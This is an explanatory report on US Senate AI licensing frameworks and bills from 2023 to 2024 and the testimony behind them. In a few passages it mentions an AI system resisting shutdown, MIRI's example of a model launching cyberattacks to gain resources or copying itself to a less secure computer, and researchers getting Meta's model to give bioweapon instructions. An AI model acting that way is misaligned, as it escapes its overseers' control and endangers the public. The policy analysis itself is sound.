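Blumenthal and Hawley did not adopt either of the ways Altman had described for deciding which models were powerful enough to need a license. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary of the May hearing, he said an agency could set stricter requirements as systems got larger or, as he preferred, set thresholds for capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people or help create new biological agents. The framework gives only GPT-4 as an example. A company with a slightly weaker model, or one as good as GPT-4 but much cheaper to train, could not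 have worked out from the text whether it needed a license.

The testing requirement is also looser than Amodei's proposal that models pass safety tests before release. The framework requires a company to have a testing program to get a license but doesn't require any particular result, so a company whose tests found something alarming could still meet the condition as written. The oversight body might have added a required result through its own rules, but the senators did not say whether it could.

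Bengio and Russell also asked for licenses, so this pillar matches three witnesses' proposals in theme, and Blumenthal attributed it to Altman. The closest match in wording, though, is with Blumenthal's own opening remarks at the July hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record of those remarks includes "establishing a licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development", exactly the words he used to describe the framework in September. The outline of the pillar therefore predates the July witnesses' spoken testimony.

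He could have found the idea elsewhere. On 25 May 2023, nine days after Altman testified, Microsoft called for a new agency and for licenses covering both highly capable models and the data centers that train and run them, as Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft was OpenAI's close partner, so the two proposals may not have been independent. In June, Dewey Murdick, executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new agency or organization to check how people were using AI and "to license AI software". Hendrix also published a transcript of that hearing, and CSET later quoted Murdick's words in its response to the framework. A senator's staff could easily have read this testimony, but like the others, it is only a thematic match. The idea of a new technology regulator was also not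 new in the Senate. Pillsbury noted that two Democrats, Michael Bennet and Peter Welch, reintroduced a bill to create one just two days after the May hearing.

So many people proposed licenses or an agency in the same four months that the licensing pillar might have read much the same without Altman's testimony. His support probably mattered more for persuading other senators, since he was asking for regulation of his own company.

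The pillar also includes ideas that the witnesses had not stressed. Strong conflict-of-interest rules would bind the body's staff, to stop the industry from capturing its regulator. The body would report on AI's economic effects, including on jobs. The senators would also consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law. Blumenthal explained his interest in state enforcement at the September hearing, saying that he and Hawley, both former attorneys general, had "a deep and abiding affection" for the powers of that office. He had also raised jobs in May, when he told Altman that mass unemployment was his nightmare.

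### Liability, exports, transparency and children

The second pillar would let the oversight body and private citizens sue AI companies for breaching privacy, violating civil rights or causing other harms, and would clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Marcus and Altman had both told the subcommittee that companies should bear responsibility, but the thematic match is weak. Blumenthal had put the idea of private lawsuits to the July panel, whose members nodded, and the Section 230 clause restates the bill that he and Hawley had introduced in June. The pillar also calls for direct bans on sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had been working on deepfakes in elections, and Blumenthal credited her with raising that danger when he listed possible rules in July.

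For national security, the senators proposed export controls, sanctions and other limits on sending advanced models, chips and related equipment to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that grossly violate human rights. This resembles Amodei's recommendation to secure the supply chain, but he had also asked for strict cybersecurity at the companies that store models, which the framework does not address. Export controls alone would not prevent a model from being stolen. Another obvious possible source for the proposal is the Biden administration's October 2022 restrictions on sales of some advanced chips to China. Blumenthal cited those restrictions as a first step at the September hearing and did not mention Amodei in that connection, so the link to testimony is thematic.

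The transparency pillar matches the testimony best, because nearly everyone had agreed on it. Developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limits, accuracy and safety, partly in simple language, which is close to what Marcus wanted. They would also have to give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate models, an idea Blumenthal had raised in his opening remarks at both earlier hearings. Users would have a right to know that they were dealing with AI, and companies would have to watermark deepfakes or identify them by other technical means. Russell had asked in July for "an absolute right to know" whether one is talking to a person or a machine, but that wording is too ordinary to count as a textual match, especially as Altman and Montgomery had said similar things in May.

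The same pillar includes a public database of models and the serious incidents they had caused. In July, Blumenthal had suggested incident reporting modeled on aviation's. CSET had worked on ways to record and classify AI incidents since 2020, and its response to the framework offered the AI Incident Database as a starting point. The idea could have come from Blumenthal's suggestion or CSET's work, neither of which involved a witness at the subcommittee's hearings.

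The last pillar, on consumers and children, would require companies that deploy AI in high-risk situations to install "safety brakes". Blumenthal had told the July panel that this was Microsoft's term. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had not yet testified when the framework came out, but the senators had talked to the company, and Blumenthal mentioned conversations with Smith when he opened the September hearing. His office's announcement, in *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), listed Smith among the witnesses at the hearings that the framework followed, while noting that he would testify the next Tuesday.

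The framework changed the meaning of "safety brake." Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, used the term for a mechanism that disengages or turns off an AI system when it behaves in an unintended way, for example while running a power grid. He compared it to the brake that catches an elevator when the cable fails. The framework's examples are a notice that AI is making a decision and a right to have a human review it, which resemble Montgomery's requests for disclosure and contact with a real person. These would protect someone refused a loan, but they would not shut down an AI system that malfunctioned while running a power grid. The framework's clearest textual match is therefore with a company outside the hearings, and it shows that the senators borrowed the phrase but not that they adopted the proposal.

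The pillar also calls for consumers to have control over how AI systems use their personal data and for "strict limits" on generative AI involving children. Hawley is the most likely source of these provisions. Before the witnesses spoke at the July hearing, he listed his legislative priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and all four appear in the framework.

### What the framework left out

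The senators' two-page framework kept the institutions that witnesses had proposed but left out most of the technical conditions. It sets no threshold for training compute, no required test result and no deadlines.

| What the witness asked for | What the framework has |
|---|---|
| Altman: licenses above a capability threshold | Licenses, with GPT-4 as an example but no threshold |
| Bengio: registration above a set amount of training compute | Registration, with no mention of compute |
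| Amodei: tests that a model must pass | A testing program, with no required result |
| Amodei: security standards for stored models | Nothing |
| Amodei: public funding for measuring risks | Nothing |
| Bengio: research on countermeasures against rogue AI | Nothing |
| Russell: recall for forbidden behavior and a way to shut systems down | "Safety brakes", meaning notice and human review |
| Marcus: openness about training data | Disclosure of essential information about training data |
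| Montgomery: disclosure to consumers and access to a real person | Notice and a right to human review |

The framework also never mentions biological weapons or loss of control, the dangers that took up much of the July testimony. Blumenthal, who had found that testimony frightening, said in July that the new agency should invest in countermeasures against AI that was out of control and resisted being switched off. He also wanted legal limits on AI in nuclear warfare. The framework includes neither proposal. Its general requirement for risk management could have covered all of these dangers, but only if the oversight body interpreted it that way.

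### The hearing of 12 September 2023

Three witnesses responded to the framework before the subcommittee: Smith; William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. All three accepted some kind of license but disagreed about what should need one.

Smith was the framework's strongest supporter. He called licensing "indispensable" for certain high-risk scenarios, though not sufficient for every problem, and compared it to a driver's license. In his written testimony he proposed requirements that the senators had left out. A developer might have to notify the government before starting a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities and have outside experts test the model. Smith also wanted data centers to be licensed. Their operators would have to meet security standards, know who their customers were and be able to stop an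 AI system controlling critical infrastructure. Developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed data centers.

Microsoft sold that kind of data center capacity, so a rule requiring developers to use licensed facilities could have brought it customers. But the rule also has a sound safety argument, since the data center operator has another chance to intervene if the safeguards inside an application fail.

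Smith wanted the new body to leave some work to existing agencies. He said the Food and Drug Administration should still approve drugs and would need to learn how to assess AI. This partly accepted Montgomery's view that existing agencies should regulate uses of AI, but Smith still wanted a central regulator for the most advanced models.

Dally was more reserved. In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, Dally (2023) wrote that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements", as driving, medicine and banking already are. But when he spoke, he said they "could be" subject to enhanced licensing "when necessary". Both times he meant licenses for services such as a medical chatbot. He wrote that the thousands of startups working on AI models and techniques should face the same regulation as any other business.

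Dally also rejected one of the main reasons for licensing models. He told the senators that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was "science fiction, not reality", because a model can affect only what people connect its output to. For anything critical, he said, people could keep a human between the model and the harm. Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true. People can limit what an AI system does, as Dally argued, but competing companies may not choose to. Bengio and Russell had asked for rules partly because they did not trust companies to limit their systems voluntarily.

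Hartzog thought much of the framework's approach was too weak. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023), he called transparency, bias mitigation, ethical principles and individual control over data "half-measures", necessary but not enough. He said the same of audits, assessments and certifications, which he thought companies turn into box-checking. That objection would also apply to a license that depended on maintaining the right programs.

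In his written testimony, Hartzog supported licensing as a condition of entering the market. He liked that it reverses the burden of proof, so that companies have to justify a system before the public bears the risk. He wanted Congress to add duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality toward the people whom AI systems affect, like those the law has long imposed in relationships of unequal power. He would ban some practices outright, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and social scoring. He said that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a particular system should exist.

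Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether a company would need a license to train a model, to sell access to one, or to use one in a product. Smith answered that it should mostly be a license to deploy. He said a future "GPT-12" would need certification before release, much as Boeing needs the aviation regulator to certify a new plane before selling it to an airline. Under his plan, companies would only have to notify an independent authority about training. His plan was narrower than Altman's, which covered development as well as release.

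Ossoff also asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models at any given time or every model above a fixed level of capability. A fixed level would cover more models as the technology spreads. Smith said people in industry, government and universities were still working on that question. Dally thought the answer depended on the application, and that a model that chose medical procedures would need regulation while one that controlled a building's temperature would not. Ossoff reminded him that someone would have to define the law's scope in words.

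Hawley hardly discussed licensing. He spent much of his time pressing Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13 and to close the company's research centers in China. Smith did not commit to raising the age. When Smith said there was a licensing obligation because he was not asking for trust, Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet.

### Why no licensing bill followed

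Blumenthal said at the hearing that he hoped to achieve legislation by the end of the year. Quartz (2023) took this to mean passing a law, while Inside Privacy reported that the aim was a detailed proposal. The senators achieved neither and did not explain why at the hearing or in the announcement, so the reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances and from the objections people raised at the time.

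The simplest explanation is that the plan was not ready to become a bill. A drafter would first have to answer Ossoff's questions about who needs a license, for what, and above what threshold, and the framework gives only examples. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the subcommittee, said senators were "not nearly ready" to write a sensible bill and would more likely take "baby steps". Under his own bill, consumers would be told when a machine had produced something and who owned the machine. On the day of the hearing, Klobuchar and Hawley introduced a bill against deceptive AI content in elections. Kennedy's prediction held for at least these senators, who had narrow bills while the licensing plan remained an outline.

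Smith defended the framework's lack of detail because he thought Congress could lay a foundation and learn as it went. Russell had made a related argument in July, that an agency can write rules as the technology changes. But Congress would still have to define the agency's powers clearly enough for companies to know whether the law applied to them.

#### Other efforts in the Senate

The licensing plan also competed for attention with other Senate work on AI. On the afternoon of the hearing, senators on the Commerce Committee held their own, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The next day, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held the first of his AI Insight Forums, a closed-door meeting with business leaders that the law firm Kramer Levin called unprecedented. Blumenthal insisted that his work complemented Schumer's. Hawley said of the forum, "that is what it is",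 and thanked Smith for answering questions in public.

These efforts help explain why a bill would have struggled to pass, although any single senator could still have introduced one. As majority leader, Schumer largely decided what reached the Senate floor, and he had his own process. Blumenthal spoke in September of the need to build a coalition, which suggests that he did not have one. That December, a single objection from Cruz stopped even the much smaller bill on Section 230. A new regulator with power over the country's most valuable industry would have met far more resistance.

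#### Protection for large companies

Critics of licensing worry that it would protect the companies that ask for it, a natural suspicion given that Microsoft and OpenAI supported it. A large company can pay for lawyers and auditors and wait months for a license, while a startup may run out of money first. Smith acknowledged the problem when he told Ossoff that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could manage it. Dally warned against concentrating AI tools in a few powerful firms.

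Defenders replied that if the threshold is high enough, only companies that can already spend enormous sums on training will need a license. Smith said that people should not have to get one for work that did not really need it. Russell thought the burden could be modest and pointed to the permits that restaurants need. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules were also a partial answer, because they would make it harder for the industry to control its regulator. These replies do not settle the matter without a threshold, because the number of small companies affected depends almost entirely on where Congress sets it.

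This fear did not stop Hawley from endorsing licensing. In July he said the true nightmare was AI in the hands of one, two or three corporations, and two months later he put his name to the framework. The same fear may have put off other senators, but nobody at the September hearing gave it as a reason to reject the plan.

#### Open models

Licensing is difficult to combine with open models because revoking a company's license does not retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. Bengio had proposed restricting the most competent models to license holders, accepting that this would end open release at the frontier. Smith backed licensing but told the senators in writing to consider its effect on open-source models and the importance of keeping that ecosystem innovative.

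Smith also gave Ossoff a harder case. GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well, he said, but it was expensive to create, so only a handful of companies would have anything like it, which made it relatively easy to regulate. He contrasted it with a small open model, released by a university researcher, that does only four things well, one of which could help someone create a dangerous virus. A threshold based on size or general ability would miss that model, and requiring a license for every small model would burden thousands of harmless projects. Smith's partial solution was to build safeguards into data centers, so that open models could run there without being available for the worst uses. Those safeguards would not cover a model running on someone's own machine, a gap Ossoff raised when he asked about devices that were not online.

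The framework does not mention open models. The senators would have had to decide how to treat them before writing a bill, and any decision would have drawn opposition. This is a plausible explanation for the missing bill, but the evidence does not show that this unsolved problem is what stopped them.

#### The executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, seven weeks after the hearing. It required developers of the largest models to report on their training and share the results of safety tests with the government. The order may have made a law seem less urgent. But unlike a licensing law, it gave no official the power to refuse a release, and the next president could cancel it, as President Trump did in January 2025. The bill that Blumenthal and Hawley introduced in September 2025 still did not set up a licensing system, which suggests that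 the order had not been the main obstacle.

#### Competition with China

The argument about foreign competition was already prominent at the hearing. Dally said that no country and no company controlled a "chokepoint" in AI development. He told Ossoff that the finished parameters of even a very large model would fit on a large USB drive, and that people who could not create models in the United States would create them elsewhere. He therefore thought the government could effectively regulate how people used and deployed models, but would find it hard to regulate their creation. He made a similar case against strict limits on chip exports, arguing that customers would buy from another country, programmers would write their software for that country's chips, and the United States would lose its lead. NVIDIA made its money selling chips, so it had an interest in this conclusion.

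Defenders of licensing disagreed with Dally about the facts as well as the policy. Altman had told senators in May that the limited supply of competitive chips gave the United States power over other countries. Smith said that American companies led in chips, cloud computing and foundation models, and suggested export rules that tied the three together. For instance, a country that the US government had some concerns about could still buy American chips if they went to a licensed data center that checked its customers and was run by a trusted company. If Dally was right about chokepoints, Amodei's plan to buy time for strict rules by controlling the supply chain would not work. Smith also replied on moral grounds that he never wanted to look back and say his company had done something bad because somebody else would have done it otherwise.

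The argument about competition with China may help explain why licensing did not recover after the senators missed their deadline in 2023, because licensing's best-known supporter in industry came to use it. It does not explain the missed deadline, since the senators had already heard the argument and had included export controls in the framework partly to deal with that competition.

### Altman's change of position

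Altman raised licensing at the May 2023 hearing before any senator did. Six days later, according to Pillsbury, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect the most advanced systems, require audits and restrict their deployment.

In May 2025 he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. According to press accounts, he said that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI models would be disastrous for the American lead. This is hard to reconcile with his position in 2023, when he wanted to require licenses for the most powerful models, because a license to release a model is government approval to release it.

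He may have become more worried about Chinese competitors, or less worried about the models. OpenAI also had more to lose from delay by then, and he was speaking to a chairman who opposed heavy regulation. It is impossible to tell from the two statements alone which of these mattered. Blumenthal had singled him out by name as a source for the framework, but he no longer supported its main proposal.

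## How did national security testimony feed the Romney group's 2024 framework?

Romney's group cited a hearing by its title, while Blumenthal and Hawley cited none in their framework. The fifth finding in the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) cites "Advanced Technology: Examining Threats to National Security", held in September 2023. According to the finding, senators heard there that advanced AI models could help create extreme risks to national security and that the government might lack the authority to respond.

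This finding in the bill comes almost word for word from a letter sent eight months earlier. On 16 April 2024, Romney, Jack Reed (a Rhode Island Democrat), Jerry Moran (a Kansas Republican) and Angus King (a Maine independent) sent the letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, with their framework attached. The explicit citation is therefore part of the framework as well as the bill. Its footnote names only one of the hearing's three witnesses, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government.

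### The hearing of 19 September 2023

Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired the subcommittee that held the hearing, and Romney was its ranking member. The other three senators who signed the framework, Reed, Moran and King, did not sit on the subcommittee. Hassan did not sign the framework, but she co-sponsored the bill in December 2024.

*Advanced Technology* (2023), the official hearing record from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, shows that Romney arrived worried and well briefed. He said AI's frightening side weighed more heavily in his thinking. Before any witness spoke, he listed ideas he had already heard: an international agreement, a separate federal agency, expert testing of new models before release, and tracking of powerful chips. The last three appear in the framework in some form. The witnesses can't have introduced him to those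 ideas, though they could have given him details and reasons.

Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had worked on AI at the Defense Department. He argued that dangerous technologies were getting cheaper and simpler. The American biological weapons program of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps toward a biological weapon with only a handful of trained staff, though its attempts failed. Since then, gene editing had let even amateurs modify viruses.

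None of that depended on AI, but Allen connected it to AI when he answered questions. He said governments control dangerous pathogens mainly by listing them, and AI could help someone design an unlisted one. He wanted research into recognizing such pathogens from their genes. He also thought Congress should consider a new agency, or a new organization inside an existing one, for general-purpose AI. In his view, existing regulators could handle a system that only recognizes vehicles in satellite images, but a chatbot that advises on medicine, money and submarine design did not fit their structure. He did not offer a detailed proposal, but he had just hired staff to work one out.

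Alstott had a detailed proposal ready. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, asked the government to:

- make the owners of very large computing clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations on them;
- make developers of frontier models guard them against theft and leaks, during training and afterwards;
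- have independent assessors judge whether a frontier model threatens national security, before training, at intervals during it and again before release, and hold back models that are not safe enough;
- set up a safe harbor in which companies and agencies could share safety problems;
- make sellers of synthetic genes, and of the machines that produce them, check their customers;
- require screening of synthetic genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for signs that it could cause disease.

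Alstott compared the assessments to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. When James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, asked the panel what "responsible AI" meant, Alstott said the phrase was too vague to be useful. He explained that regulators approve launches that point away from people's houses, rather than judging whether a rocket is responsible.

His argument about missing authority was also narrower than Altman's or Russell's case for an AI agency. He agreed with Senator Todd Young of Indiana that existing agencies could already deal with most uses of AI, as the Department of Transportation could with self-driving cars. But he said no part of the government had clear authority to stop somebody who was about to deploy an AI system that would predictably get millions of people killed. He suggested starting with that gap because Americans disagree about many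 values but largely agree on national security and public safety. The Romney group did the same, and left bias, jobs and elections to other proposals.

The third witness, Dewey Murdick of CSET, had suggested to a House committee that June that AI software be licensed. He doubted that chatbots added much to the risk of biological weapons, because the information barrier was "already extremely low". He thought screening DNA orders and managing genomic data better were probably higher priorities. He asked for incident reporting, stronger auditors and a catalog of the powers agencies already had, and he warned that a new organization should start small. The senators left his doubt out of their letter and later out of the bill's findings, which makes the panel look more united than it was.

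Romney told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations, and that senators were not going to work out safeguards for each stage of development and draft a bill around them. He said that if he were running a company, he would first put someone in charge, and he asked who that should be. Seven months later, he and three colleagues published an outline that included safeguards at each stage and four options for who should be in charge.

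### Other warnings from security experts

In March 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, testified to the full Homeland Security committee, on which Romney and Hassan both sat. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) warned of new cyber weapons, large disinformation attacks and advanced biological weapons. Two of his eight recommendations resemble parts of the Romney group's framework. He wanted the government to consider creating a regulatory framework for AI and tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an overview of his testimony to an Armed Services subcommittee that April, he said the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons without reliable defenses against them kept him up at night.

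Alstott wrote that his testimony built on what Matheny had already told Congress, so the two count as one source. An idea they both raised may have reached Romney's staff six months before the September hearing.

The senators' letter also quotes Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who testified before the Energy Committee on 7 September 2023. Stevens (2023) warned briefly that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat, but he spent most of his testimony asking for a government AI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. King was at that hearing (FedScoop, 2023), so at least two of the senators behind the framework had attended a hearing that the letter cites.

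The letter does not cite Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, although his proposals come close to the framework in places. Inglesby (2023) testified to a health subcommittee on 8 November, nine days after President Biden signed the executive order on AI. He praised the order but listed what it lacked. As he read it, the order required companies to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, but did not require them to do any. He also found it unclear whether any agency could audit a model or act on one that failed.

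Inglesby wanted Congress to require red-teaming for models with serious biological risks and to have an agency audit them. The agency would first report on what new powers it needed, which might include pausing or ending a model's development. He did not ask Congress to let it stop releases immediately. He also wanted all buyers of synthetic DNA to be required to use suppliers that screen orders and customers. The executive order imposed this requirement only on recipients of federal research money, which he believed was because the executive branch had no authority over other buyers.

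### The framework of April 2024

The four senators proposed federal oversight of AI models that could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Their framework would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold they took from the executive order, if the models were either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the Office of Senator Jack Reed described these models as "still yet to be developed".

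The rules would cover a frontier model from the chips used to train it to its public release. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI would report big purchases or heavy use to an oversight body and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. A developer would notify the body before starting to train a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or leaks of the model. The body could also require reports on these steps.

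The developer would need a license before release. The oversight body would evaluate the model only to decide whether it had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. Licenses would come in tiers. A low-risk model could get one for open-source release, while a riskier model might be limited to vetted customers or restricted public use. A regulator cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so the tiers were one way to decide beforehand whether to allow open release.

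The senators offered Congress four options for the oversight body: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or an interagency group modeled on the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Under any option, the body's staff would include AI scientists and specialists in each kind of weapon. The body would also study new risks and report on them to Congress.

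None of the four senators credited a witness in the press release. The links to testimony come from the letter's footnotes and from comparing texts.

| Part of the framework | Nearest testimony | Other possible sources | Link to testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four risks | Alstott; Stevens | Official threat reports; the executive order | Explicit citation |
| Reports on large computing resources and checks on customers | Alstott; Matheny on tracking hardware | The executive order | Thematic match |
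| Notice before training | Smith | The executive order | Thematic match |
| Cybersecurity standards | Alstott; Amodei | The executive order's reporting rules | Thematic match |
| Evaluation and license before release | Alstott on holding back unsafe models; Altman and Smith on licenses | The Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Thematic match |
| License tiers | Bengio on keeping the most capable models to license holders | None obvious | Weak thematic match |
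| Options for the oversight body | Alstott's answer to Romney | Romney's own questions | Close to a textual match |

The senators could have compiled the letter's list of risks without any hearing testimony, so the explicit citation of testimony is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, at least for that list. Only five of the letter's 28 footnotes point to statements at congressional hearings. The senators also cited the Defense Department's biodefense review, an advisory report to the State Department, the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and a British government paper, among others.

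However, the letter cites only Alstott for the claim that the government may lack authority over such risks. That claim is the reason to pass a law, since a danger that agencies can already deal with might need only more money or attention. The letter also describes the models concerned as "broadly capable", a phrase that Alstott used repeatedly and that appears in the framework's definition.

His answer to Romney about where to put the new authority matches the framework even more closely. In the hearing record, he names an independent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the Energy Department, and the Commerce Department, particularly its Bureau of Industry and Security. The framework includes three of these four, and its Commerce option includes the same bureau. It leaves out Homeland Security, which Romney had said at the hearing already had "so much on their plate". The overlap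 could be a coincidence, since the government has few places to put such an office and Stevens had recommended the Energy Department's laboratories for assessing risks. But Romney had asked for this advice, which makes it more likely that he used it.

Alstott had argued for oversight of AI hardware, training and release, and the framework's rules cover hardware, development and deployment. Much of the material on hardware and development could have come from the executive order, whose reporting rules covered large computing clusters as well as training. The order did not include a power to block a release, so the senators had to get that idea from another source. By April 2024, Altman, Smith and Alstott had each suggested some version of it, as had Blumenthal and Hawley in their framework.

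### What the senators left out

The framework has no counterpart to Alstott's safety tests during training or his safe harbor for sharing problems. It also has nothing on screening DNA orders, which Alstott, Murdick and Inglesby had all recommended. Allen had wanted better screening as well. Murdick recommended screening even though he doubted that chatbots added much to the biological danger. Screening would help against an attacker with or without AI. The senators may have omitted it because they were writing rules for AI models, or because the executive order had begun to address it.

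The framework also leaves out loss of control. Hassan had asked the September panel about AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and wanted hardware that would eventually run only fundamentally safe AI, similar to what Russell had proposed in July. Murdick told her he knew of no clear way to build it yet. Under the framework, the oversight body could consider only the four weapons risks, so it could not refuse a license just because a model resisted shutdown.

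The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, objected to this gap when the senators invited comments. MIRI (2024) called the framework an excellent first step but wrote that a capable model could cause a catastrophe even when its user meant well, for example by launching a cyberattack to get more resources or copying itself to a less secure computer. Because this could happen before release, MIRI wanted evaluations during development too, as Alstott had.

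MIRI also asked for explicit outside audits, because companies should not evaluate themselves. It warned that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can quickly and cheaply undo its safety training. Evaluators should therefore assume that an open model has no safety training. MIRI expected that the threshold would have to come down, because the computing power needed for a given level of ability was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing power.

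IBM opposed licensing altogether. In Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), Chris Padilla, its head of government affairs, said the government should instead hold developers and users legally liable for the harm they cause. Liability would give a company a strong reason to be careful about ordinary accidents, but it is a poor deterrent against a pandemic because no company could pay for the damage. Romney told Roll Call that a law was unlikely that year because Congress moves "as slow as molasses".

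### The evidence on biological weapons

Alstott told the senators that AI models could already help nonstate actors conceive, design and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. But when Hassan asked about this danger, Alstott said RAND was still running an experiment to measure it, comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon. He could not comment on intermediate results.

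Hassan had brought her own example, from a researcher who had told senators the week before that his team had spent $800 and a few hours getting Meta's AI system to give instructions for a biological weapon. This is good evidence that the system's safeguards were weak, but it does not establish that the instructions would have worked or that the team could not have found them in a library.

RAND's preliminary report, Mouton's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, came out later in 2023. It reported that AI could generate worrying text but left the effect on a real attack to future research. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) published the final results under the same main title in January 2024. According to RAND's summary, using the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack. DailyAI reported that no team produced a workable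 plan, and that the plans from teams with a language model were marginally less viable than those from teams with only the internet.

The senators' letter, dated almost three months after the final report, cites only the preliminary one. The senators used it to support the modest claim that certain models could produce outputs that might help somebody develop a bioweapon or carry out an attack. The final results don't strictly contradict that claim or Alstott's, since a chatbot can assist an attacker, as an encyclopedia can, without making an attack more likely to succeed. But the letter doesn't mention that the best-known experiment on the question had found no measurable effect.

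Experts also disagreed about how much the difficulty of learning to make a bioweapon protects the public. Murdick thought the information was already easy to get. Amodei had told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July, after a six-month study with biosecurity experts, that some steps in making a bioweapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. Alstott's view was closer to Amodei's. Even someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb has to find fissile material, he said, but a pandemic needs no rare ingredient, because people's cells reproduce the virus. If he was right, expertise is one of the last barriers to causing a pandemic, so a machine that supplies it is dangerous.

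Supporters of regulation could reasonably reply to the null result that the framework did not apply to the models RAND had tested. It covered future models trained with more computing power, and Mouton said that later models might close the knowledge gap. He and his colleagues also wanted to repeat the experiment with more models and more researchers, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. Inglesby conceded that the risks needed more study but found early research he had been briefed on "quite worrying". He argued that there is only one chance to get each release right because nobody can recall an open model.

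This supports testing future models before release, as the framework proposed, more strongly than it supports Alstott's claim that the danger had already arrived.

RAND's null result from 2024 would be weak evidence against a bill in 2026, because the models RAND tested are about three years old and their developers have long since replaced them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training who wanted to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These precautions are weaker evidence of danger than a measured effect would be, but they show that both companies had stopped treating the risk as hypothetical.

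## What did the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act keep and drop?

Eight months after publishing their framework, Romney, Reed, Moran and King introduced it as a bill, with Hassan as an additional sponsor. This was on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before the 118th Congress ended. Like the framework, the bill is meant to keep advanced AI models from helping people make weapons, but it doesn't require licenses. A developer would run a government-designed test on its own model and submit the results. The developer could then release the model unless an official prohibited the release.

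### From training to release

The 2024 Romney bill covers nearly the same models as the framework. A model must be trained with more than 10^26 operations and be either general-purpose or specialized in fields such as biology or cyber capabilities. It must also be "accessible to users in the United States", which is odd because the bill is about checks before release, when a model may have no outside users. The senators presumably meant models that a company intends to offer to Americans, but a company trying to avoid the law could have argued about the wording.

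A developer's duties would begin during training. An Under Secretary of Commerce heading a new office would have a year after enactment to issue mandatory standards for red-teaming and similar techniques. These standards could cover only ways to reduce CBRN and cyber risks while a company developed and trained a model, including when it chose and processed the data. For example, the office might tell companies to leave certain virology papers out of their training data. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would develop or choose standards for protecting model weights. Developers would have to follow both sets of standards and report how they were doing so.

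The sponsors' publicity made the bill's standards sound more voluntary than they were. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, describes the bill as helping developers "identify red-teaming best practices," but under the text the U.S. Senate printed, developers "shall implement" the standards.

Before release, the developer would put its model through an evaluation designed by the Under Secretary, which the sponsors called a "take-home test." It would then send the Under Secretary its findings and written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The Under Secretary could choose whether to start a review, and would have to finish any review within 90 days of accepting the notice. During a review, officials would assess the developer's results using a standard rubric, ask for any other material they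 needed, and decide whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs.

If it had not, the Under Secretary could prohibit deployment. The Under Secretary would have to tell the company the decision within five days of the end of the review, and would have to explain it. The company could then ask for a second review, which would have priority and its own 90-day limit. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have another 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A company that lost both reviews and then appealed might wait about nine months for a final answer. The bill does not mention any appeal to a court.

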